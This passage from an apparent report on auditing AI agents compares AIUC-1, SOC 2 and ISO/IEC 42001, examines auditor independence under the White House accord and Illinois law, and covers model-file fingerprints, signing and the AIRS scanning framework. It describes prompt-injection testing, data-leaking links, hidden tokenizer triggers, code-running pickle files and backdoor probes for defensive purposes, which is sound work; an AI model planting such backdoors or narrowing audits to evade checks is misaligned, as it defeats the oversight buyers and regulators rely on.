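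### AIUC-1, a standard for one product

AIUC-1 is the only standard discussed here that leads to a certificate for a particular AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the 15 July release, which has 51 requirements in six domains: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm to society. Some are optional, and others apply only to certain kinds of agent.

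Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that the vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. The customer-service agent's vendor should restrict it to approved tools, check the details of each call, cap the value or number of transactions and keep a log. The vendor may also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but AIUC treats this control as supplemental, so a certified agent could issue refunds without human approval. Checking the model's files against a cryptographic fingerprint is also a "may" control, so an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't establish the identity claim unless the vendor chose that control and the auditor examined it.

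In the requirement on "cross-customer data exposure", "customer" seems to mean a business that buys the agent, because AIUC's examples include data from competitors and separate encryption for each tenant. On that reading, the requirement would protect one online shop's data from another shop. To check that two shoppers' data is kept separate within the same shop, the auditor would have to rely mainly on a different requirement, which limits the agent's access to data by task, user role and context.

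The vendor and the auditor first scope the audit by identifying the agent, its architecture and the evidence they need, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. The auditor then reviews the evidence, which Sensiba says includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests itself. The auditor compiles a report for AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) reports that the process usually takes four to eight weeks and that AIUC's own team helps the vendor close gaps before testing begins. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, so it has several conflicts of interest.

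AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against the standard. The scenarios include prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe use of tools. Outside testers must repeat the tests of tool calls, harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers and false statements at least every three months, and the vendor should arrange adversarial testing just as often. Fin, another vendor of customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts twelve months.

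Quarterly retests are an advantage over a yearly audit, but a vendor could replace its model the day after a test and run the new one for nearly three months before outside testers attack it. During that time, buyers depend on the internal tests that AIUC-1 requires before important changes. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* sensibly advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

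Zeltser, a security executive, also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and with which tools and data flows. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, roughly a system that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy, but the July release of the standard lists its requirements without one. The hypothetical vendor could therefore certify the part that answers questions and leave out a helper program that issues the refunds.

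Sources disagree about who accredits AIUC-1 auditors. Zeltser concludes that AIUC does, and the audit firms' own statements support him. No outside accreditation body checks the auditors' competence for this standard. AIUC writes of "AIUC-1-accredited" auditors. Sensiba first held provisional accreditation while it completed an observed audit "to AIUC-1 standards", and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. ai-era's *AIUC-1* names ANAB as the accreditor, and several of the firms do hold ANAB accreditation. But Schellman's announcement ties its ANAB accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* does the same for BSI's accreditations from ANAB and two other bodies.

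AIUC-1 has nevertheless gained recognition quickly. Since June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has let companies in the STAR Registry add an AIUC-1 mark to their listings. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

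The pairing makes sense because a Type 2 report can show that ordinary safeguards worked for months, while AIUC's tests show how the agent responds to attack. A buyer should still compare what each one covers. The SOC 2 report might cover the vendor's whole platform and the certificate only one agent on it, or the two might cover different versions.

### The criteria compared

| Criteria | Who assesses | Main evidence | How long the result lasts | Status, December 2026 | What the criteria leave open |
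|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accredited certification body | Policies, risk records, signs that routines work | 3 years, with yearly surveillance | Published | Whether a given agent resists attack |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Accredited certification body | The same, for information security | 3 years, with yearly surveillance | Published | Attacks on AI that the organisation didn't consider |
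| SOC 2 | Licensed independent accountant | Tests of the vendor's own controls | No expiry; covers a past date or period | In use; revisions out for comment | Risks for which the vendor has no control |
| AI Controls Matrix | The company itself or an auditor | Plans, contracts, tests, earlier reports | Yearly assessment for AI customers | Version 1.1 | How well a control must work |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | No certification | The user decides | No set period | Overlays proposed and profile drafted in 2025 | Pass marks |
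| HITRUST | Authorised assessor, then HITRUST | Policies, procedures, proof of use | 1 or 2 years | In use | How often attacks succeed |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The vendor or an outside assessor | Design records, tests, documentation | No set period | Published | Pass marks for tests |
| OWASP AI Security Verification Standard | Any tester | A check for each numbered item | No set period | Public; no certificate | How many failures to tolerate |
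| prEN 18282, for Article 15 | Depends on the system's legal category | Still under discussion | Not settled | Draft | Gives no presumption of conformity yet |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC-accredited auditor and AIUC | Code, settings, logs, adversarial tests | 12 months, with tests at least every 3 | In use; revised quarterly | What counts as an agent |

### The injection claim in three audits

Suppose the vendor claims that, between 1 March and 31 August, no text in a chat message, attachment or order note could make version 4 of its agent send a shopper's data to anyone else.

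An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 would start by checking whether the vendor's risk assessment covers prompt injection. If it does, the auditor would ask who is responsible for the risk, which controls the vendor chose, and whether the vendor tested the agent as planned. The vendor might offer results from an outside test as evidence. LRQA, a certification and testing company, sells prompt-injection tests partly for this purpose. The auditor would treat the results mainly as a sign that the vendor's process works, and wouldn't normally repeat the attacks.

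For SOC 2, the accountant would begin with the vendor's description of its system and its promises to customers. If the vendor lists a filter for incoming messages as a control, the accountant might inspect the filter's settings, pick a sample of days between March and August, and ask for proof that the filter ran on each. They might also check that someone approved every change to the agent's permissions and followed up on alerts. Under the present criteria, the accountant may not ask about injection if the vendor lists no control against it.

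An AIUC-1 auditor would ask for much more evidence specific to the claim. The vendor would have to show its records of adversarial tests, its monitoring for injection attempts, its input filter and the technical limits on what the agent can reach. It would also need safeguards to keep personal data out of the agent's replies and logs. Another requirement covers security flaws in outputs. AIUC's examples include blocking unsafe web addresses, which would help against the data-leaking link that the vendor's first assurance case overlooked. AIUC would then test the agent by attacking it.

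The three audits differ most when tests find a weakness. Suppose the vendor's own testers extract a shopper's address in 3 of 100 attempts. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a manager with the right authority could accept the risk in writing, and the vendor could still be certified. A SOC 2 accountant could report that the filter ran every day, as the vendor said it would, even though it let three attacks through. Under AIUC-1, the vendor is expected to assign each finding to someone and set a repair deadline. But the standard's adversarial testing requirement sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so a buyer can't infer from the certificate that the rate was zero, or even low.

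None of the three auditors would automatically test the vendor's claim as written. AIUC-1 comes closest, because it includes outside tests of extra risks that the vendor defines in its own list. The vendor could add the leak of a shopper's data to that list and specify the attacker and amount of effort it has in mind. The quarterly tests would then address something much closer to its claim.

### Choosing and combining

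Schellman suggests that a company with mature AI governance start with ISO/IEC 42001, and that one with stronger technical safeguards start with AIUC-1. This gets the vendor its first certificate sooner but serves the buyer poorly, because the buyer needs evidence on the claim that matters most and may have little use for evidence on whatever the vendor found easiest. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, because AIUC-1 covers little of how the company as a whole manages AI. That is reasonable for a bank that will depend on the vendor for years, but ISO/IEC 42001 adds much less for a shop worried about leaked addresses.

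The hypothetical vendor would benefit from combining a SOC 2 Type 2 report with AIUC-1. The SOC 2 report should cover confidentiality as well as security, and its system description should name the search index, the logs and any stored memory, because the separation claim depends on all of them. The AIUC-1 audit should include the optional fingerprint check on the vendor's model, which would support part of the identity claim. If the vendor began selling to hospitals, HITRUST might be worth adding, since healthcare buyers are more likely to know it.

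Where no standard fits, an accountant can examine the vendor's claim directly or add criteria to a SOC 2 examination. The profession's rules require criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral and precise enough that two competent people would reach similar conclusions. A claim as specific as the testable separation claim could meet this requirement. The vendor might borrow some of the claim's wording from OWASP or the AI Controls Matrix. Such a report would answer the buyers' question, though they would have to read it closely and would find it harder to compare with others.

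A shop also has to check its own installation. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has configured the system properly. This applies to AIUC-1 too. If the shop connects the agent to its own stock system or raises the refund limit, it is using a configuration that nobody tested.

Combining audits saves some effort because the same access reviews and change records can serve several of them. The vendor should agree on the dates and versions with all its auditors in advance. A SOC 2 report covering version 4 from March to August and an AIUC test of version 5 in November would both be accurate, but a buyer couldn't combine them as evidence about either version.

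## Appointing an auditor: legal duties, qualifications and independence

The vendor of the customer-service agent hires an auditor because the shops that buy its product ask for a report. Governments have begun to require much bigger companies, the developers of the most advanced models, to appoint outside auditors. These requirements are fairly precise about dates but rather vague about who is fit to do the audit.

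### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page voluntary agreement that creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

The accord commits each company to four layers of checks, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company sets up internal controls on its models, and an internal team confirms that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then also assesses whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported.

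The companies agreed on dates in December. According to Stan, each company will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor to complete any work.

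This sequence is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. The auditor can wait for the standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be judging its own work.

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. As with SOC 2, undemanding controls that work could therefore earn as good a report as strict ones. The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It does not list theft of model weights or leaks of users' data, although the wording leaves room to add them. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor. A shop could learn very little about the separation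 claim from such an audit, even if the agent ran on a signatory's model.

The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't settle who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her example is an evaluator that helped design the controls, accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind, and one of her remedies, accreditation, would favour firms that already have it. But she is right about the gap, as the accord's wording shows.

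### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone further and made an outside audit compulsory. The state's House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York law requires such an audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later.

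The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to undergo the audit. This is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies. The customer-service vendor would be exempt because its revenue is too low.

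Each year the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The plan must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and the developer must follow it.

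If a developer's framework requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, the auditor would look for copies made without both approvals. If the framework requires only "appropriate access controls", the auditor has much less to test. The Act sets no minimum level of security, such as one of RAND's five levels, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass.

The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. It does not require a licence or accreditation. Because the expertise it mentions is in safety, a firm could arguably qualify without anyone who has defended a data centre against intruders.

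The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's results. It doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a large consulting contract. The Act also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls that it designed.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. In return, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable when the material would help a thief, but they can weaken the audit. An auditor who leaves without notes can't easily defend a finding that the developer disputes, and nobody can later check whether the audit was done well.

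The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail. It must also name the people involved, describe the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials can also ask for the report, but the Act allows redactions in their copy too. Officials may therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction protects sensitive information or conceals something embarrassing to the developer.

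A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act provides no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

### Laws that ask for disclosure, and the European code

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions and thresholds. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the common duties in such laws as risk assessments, governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. A large developer in California must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can lawfully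 report that none did.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to secure those models and the infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers providers one way to show that they comply. Each signatory specifies the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and non-state external attackers. The code lists independent external security reviews among the ways to check that the signatory's defences meet this goal. Signatories have some freedom to use other measures that serve the same purpose, so the code is less strict than a requirement for a fixed annual audit.

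The code is stricter about tests of the model itself. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception matters while qualified evaluators are scarce.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Outside check | Start | Rule on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Assessment of whether controls operate as intended | Hire by 31 December 2026 | "Independent", undefined |
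| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual audit of compliance, including with the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028 | Competence; no financial interest; no payment by result |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | None required; developer discloses any | January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | 1 January 2027 | None |
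| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Security reviews; model evaluations, with exceptions | August 2025 | Evaluators must be qualified and independent |

Compulsory audits can still achieve very little, as in New York City. The city's 2021 law requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The city's rules define independence better than the accord does, since they exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool or has a material financial interest in it. Yet the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. Employers had wide discretion to decide that their tool fell outside the law, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a missing audit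 was a violation.

### How auditors are themselves checked

Three professions offer to audit AI systems, and they face very different amounts of supervision.

Certification bodies have the most explicit rules. Accreditation bodies review their files, watch their auditors at work and can suspend their accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bans a certification body from advising its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certification body may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". It may teach public courses and point out weaknesses during an audit, provided it leaves the client to fix them.

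The certification auditor could therefore tell the vendor that no one reviews the agent's permissions, but the vendor would have to go elsewhere for a design that solves the problem. Although this is inconvenient, especially for a small company, it keeps the auditor from inspecting its own advice a year later.

ISO also requires the body to have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to the revenue of the companies it certifies. This covers harm caused by a client's failure to meet its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. It is not product liability insurance, so it may not compensate a shopper whose address the agent leaked.

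In the United States, a firm that issues SOC 2 reports normally undergoes a peer review every three years, in which another accounting firm reads the working papers from a sample of its engagements. The reviewer can see, for example, whether the firm tested access controls or simply accepted a screenshot. But the reviewed firm usually chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest that peer review is meant to control.

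Specialists who test models and attack agents often know the most about AI but have no comparable system. A good penetration tester may hold a personal qualification, but usually no outside body reviews a model evaluator's files. Desai sensibly points out that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. The best team for the vendor's three claims would probably include both kinds of specialist.

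Some reformers want an "auditor of auditors" for AI. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this job for audits of listed companies in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. The board inspects samples of audit files and can fine firms or bar them from these audits. An equivalent for AI could set qualifications, repeat some of the tests and remove auditors who miss obvious failures. It would need inspectors with the same rare skills as the auditors, and AI companies would probably try to hire them too.

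Three 2026 laws take smaller steps in this direction, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for independent verifiers. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license them. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for the Californian ones, so it has reason to present them as foundations. Buyers can use a register to identify an auditor they want to complain about, but it can't show that an auditor is competent until the standards exist and someone enforces them.

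### When the audited company pays

The accord and the Illinois Act both leave the developer to hire its own auditor, as the customer-service vendor will. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to please it. Illinois bans payment by result, which removes the crudest form of this incentive, but the developer can still pay the full fee for an unfavourable report and then hire another auditor.

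The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and published it in 2013. Factories there already had to commission yearly audits of their emissions. The regulator approved the auditors and limited how long they could keep the same client, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

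The trial covered 473 factories. The control group kept the existing arrangements. In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom they paid a flat fee from a central fund. Other technical staff revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a process called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

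Under the old arrangements, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, one of the main air pollutants. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms audited factories in both groups and reported more truthfully in the treatment group, which suggests that the arrangements mattered more than the auditors' own honesty.

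Average pollution from factories in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters. The factories presumably expected the regulator, which had the power to close them, to act on a truthful report.

This is strong evidence that approved auditors can mislead on a large scale when their clients choose and pay them. It doesn't show which part of the remedy worked, because every factory in the treatment group received all of it. Central payment alone, for example, might not produce the same result.

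Back-checks are probably the easiest part to transfer to AI, at least for some evidence. A second auditor can recompute a model file's fingerprint or query the order database again and should get the same answer. Even a small programme could deter fraud. If back-checkers repeat a random 10% of findings, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that they will check at least one of the findings of an auditor who invents 20.

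Attack tests are harder to back-check. A second team can replay the attacks that the first team reported, but it is more worrying if the first team never tried an important attack. If the second team finds one, the first may have been lazy, unlucky or less skilled. A back-checker could plant a few known weaknesses in a copy of the agent and count how many the auditor finds. This would measure skill and effort fairly well, but only for the kinds of weakness that were planted.

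The Gujarat auditors also had a fixed list of pollutants to measure. An AI auditor who wants to please a client rarely needs to invent a result, because narrowing the scope can have the same effect. If the vendor leaves the search index out of the audit, the auditor can truthfully report that it found no path from one customer's data to another's. Random assignment and central payment would help here only if someone other than the vendor also set the scope.

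Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. AI customer-service agents are similar enough to one another that such a pool could exist for them within a few years. Developers of frontier models would object, with some reason, to giving a randomly chosen firm access to their weights. A regulator could address this by vetting a short list of firms in advance and choosing from it at random. Central payment is simpler because a public body or an industry fund could collect a levy and pay the auditors without starting a dispute over access to companies' secrets.

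### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes its own standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor picks its auditor from AIUC's list, so the auditor has an incentive to please both the vendor and AIUC.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites one critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC similarly gains customers when vendors find the certificate attainable, and more certificates mean more agents to insure.

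AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because the company itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, since a rating agency could misjudge a bond and keep its fee, whereas an insurer that misjudges an agent may have to pay a claim. Insurers have improved safety this way before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers funded the testing organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money. But that organisation tested products and did not sell insurance.

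The reply depends on facts about the policies. If other insurers back them, AIUC may bear only part of a loss. If a certified vendor doesn't buy insurance, AIUC risks its reputation but faces no claim. The policy may also exclude or cap the losses that matter most to a shop's customers, such as those from a leaked address.

Even an insurer that bears every loss mainly needs an accurate estimate of the risk for its own use. It can profitably insure a fairly weak agent by charging a higher premium. The buyer sees a certificate, which looks the same for a weak agent as for a strong one. AIUC's incentive is therefore a better reason to trust its private risk estimate than to trust that its pass mark is high. If AIUC published test results and premiums for each agent, buyers could benefit from that estimate.

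AIUC helps vendors close gaps before testing. This would probably conflict with ISO/IEC 42006 if the standard applied to AIUC, but it doesn't, so AIUC breaks no rule. A buyer who wants advice and testing kept separate should still ask for a penetration test by a firm that AIUC neither approved nor paid.

### Questions for a candidate auditor

Before signing a contract with a firm, the vendor can ask it the following questions, and a shop can ask the vendor for the answers.

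- Who will do the work, and what have they done before? The separation claim needs someone who has audited database permissions, and the injection claim needs someone who has broken into AI agents. The firm should name both.
- Who checks your work, and for which standard? Accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 says nothing about a firm's skill at testing an agent.
- Did you, or a company you own, design or recommend any of the safeguards you would examine? If so, another firm should examine those.
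- How much of your income comes from us, and what else do you hope to sell us? A firm that earns a third of its revenue from one client will find it hard to fail that client.
- Which parts of the system would you refuse to leave out? A good candidate will ask about the search index and the logs before the vendor mentions them.
- When did you last give a client an unfavourable conclusion, and what happened? The firm can answer without naming the client.
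- May you keep notes and evidence, and who can inspect them later? If the vendor forbids notes, the firm should explain how anyone could review its work.
- Would you accept a back-check of a random sample of your findings by a firm that our buyers choose? The vendor would have to pay for it, but the offer costs an honest auditor little.
- If your conclusion turns out to be wrong through carelessness, who can claim against you, and up to what amount? Many contracts limit this to the client, which leaves the shops with nothing.

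## Automatic evidence from the model files

Once the vendor of the customer-service agent has appointed an auditor, the easiest place to start is the folder that holds the agent's model. The folder contains the weights, which developers usually split into several large files called shards. It also contains a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table for cutting text into the pieces a model reads) and sometimes adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. Software can show almost beyond doubt whether any of these files has changed since its review, but it is much worse at showing whether the file was safe at the time.

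### Fingerprints and signatures

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 256-bit number, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the auditor calculates the fingerprints in March and again in August and gets the same numbers, the files have not changed.

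The auditor has to calculate the fingerprints directly from the model files, because a list from the vendor shows only what the vendor wrote down. The fingerprints also have to match those of the reviewed model exactly. Many vendors compress a model by storing its weights less precisely (quantization). The compressed model may behave much like the original, but it has different fingerprints, so a review of the original doesn't automatically cover it.

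A fingerprint doesn't show who produced a file. To show that, the developer signs the list of fingerprints with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has published a standard format for such signatures. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced software that signs models of any format and size. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), the format is now part of two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle.

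A valid signature offers little protection unless the user checks who signed the model. An attacker could publish an altered model under a name that resembles the developer's and sign it with their own key. To guard against this, the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the signer identity the user expects and the login provider that confirms it.

Build provenance is a record of how a model was built. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, sets out what the record should contain. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, an entry on Sigstore's GitHub page by a developer known as ralphbean, explains that the signature covers integrity and origin, the SLSA record covers the build, and a bill of materials lists the components. The invented vendor's build record should name the open-weight model the vendor started from, the support conversations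 it used for fine-tuning and the version of its training code. The auditor can't easily confirm the record by repeating the training, because small differences in how processors round numbers can change the final weights and therefore the fingerprints. A record that the build service signs automatically is more convincing than one that an engineer can edit.

### Unsafe formats and overlooked parts

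Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a common Python format, can run code as soon as a program loads the file, so an attacker can use it to take over the vendor's machine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanning as the first defence. A simpler defence is to accept only formats that cannot run code, such as safetensors, which holds just the numbers and their labels. Software can enforce this rule without recognising any particular attack.

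The auditor also needs an inventory of the smaller parts. An adapter can change what the agent does while the main weights still match their fingerprints. An attacker can alter the tokenizer so that an innocent-looking word becomes a hidden signal, or put instructions in the descriptive data that comes with the weights. A check of only the largest files would miss all of these.

An AI bill of materials records the parts in a machine-readable list. CycloneDX, developed by OWASP, is one of two widely used formats. Version 1.7, defined in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers machine learning models. In *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, OWASP scheduled the next version for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. Version 2.0 will record who reached each conclusion, by what method and on what evidence, so a buyer could tell the vendor's statements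 from the auditor's.

The other format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, for testing only, and warned that features may change before the stable release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updates to the format's sections on AI, datasets and security.

Governments have begun to specify what these lists should contain. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes voluntary guidance on AI bills of materials from the G7 countries and the European Union. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) followed in July and covers software in general. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the CISA guidance raises the number of basic data fields from seven to 17 and adds fingerprints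 and signatures, but offers no way to detect an omission. If the vendor leaves an adapter off its list, the list can still be correctly formatted, so the auditor has to compare it with the folder.

### The AI Risk Scanning framework

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory have tried to turn these checks into a single automated procedure. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) presents the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework and the three pilots that led to it.

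The first pilot, Smurf, produced a very full bill of materials with ten categories, from architecture to ethics. Complete documentation did not lead to an understanding of the model's security. Many entries rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do at scale.

The second pilot, OPAL, tested the form on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information the publisher had never released. The team concluded that a form should mainly cover things someone can verify, tie each question to a threat, and have separate questions for a model's developer and the company that deploys it. They also realised that a list of components doesn't show how those components combine to create a weakness.

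The third pilot replaced most of the form-filling with scans that test the model and save the results as evidence. AIRS has 41 fields in five categories.

| Category | Fields | Compulsory | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 5 | Version, licence, fingerprint of every file |
| Packaging and serialization safety | 10 | 3 | Permitted formats, scan for unsafe ones, results of loading checks |
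| Structure and adapters | 8 | 0 | Base model, quantization, adapters and their fingerprints |
| Runtime probes | 8 | 0 | Tests for training contamination, backdoors and leaks |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 5 | 0 | Benchmark results, training-data cutoff |

All eight required fields describe the model's identity or packaging, so a vendor could fill them all in without testing for a backdoor. A signature is only recommended.

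Nathanson and colleagues chose the fields using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. They list 22 threats that can show up in a model's own files or behaviour and group them under eight ATLAS threat types. One type, "AI/ML Supply Chain Compromise", includes files that run code on loading, which AIRS counters with a format scan and a loader that rejects such files. Another, "Manipulate AI Model", includes silent edits to the weights, which fingerprints reveal, and injected adapters, which an inventory should reveal. They leave out connected tools, document stores and agents, so AIRS can't show whether the vendor's claims about separation and injection are true.

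They also compared 26 of the fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. By their count, SPDX covers nine of the fields and CycloneDX seven, although they describe the overlap with SPDX as strong and with CycloneDX as minimal. Neither format has a field for loading rules or probe results.

The team demonstrated AIRS on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The loader accepted a genuine shard whose fingerprint matched, blocked a file in an unsafe format, and rejected a shard in which the team had altered one byte. AIRS saved each decision as signed evidence.

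The demonstration shows that the loader enforces its rules, but both attacks were easy to catch. Any program that compares fingerprints will detect an altered byte. A capable attacker would try to change the shard before anyone took its fingerprint, or change the list of fingerprints too.

### Triage and acceptance

AIRS also includes a probe for contamination, which is the presence of a text, such as a test question, in the model's training data. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so the probe flags texts to which the model assigns an unusually high probability.

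Nathanson and colleagues report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random contaminated item scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.646, against 0.512 for the control. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of clean items, the probe detected 50% of contaminated items and the control detected 26.7%.

The control detected 26.7% of contaminated items, but a method that guesses should detect only about 5% at that threshold. This is a reason for caution about the sample, which had only 30 items. The two detection rates correspond to 15 and 8 items, so a few different texts could have changed the comparison considerably.

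Even if the probe's figures are exactly right, most of its flags will be wrong when contamination is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 texts and 1% are contaminated. The probe flags 50 of the 100 contaminated texts and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of correct flags is

50 / (50 + 495) ≈ 0.092

or about nine in a hundred. The 9,455 texts without a flag still include 50 contaminated ones, so passing the probe lowers the chance that a text is contaminated only from 1% to about 0.5%.

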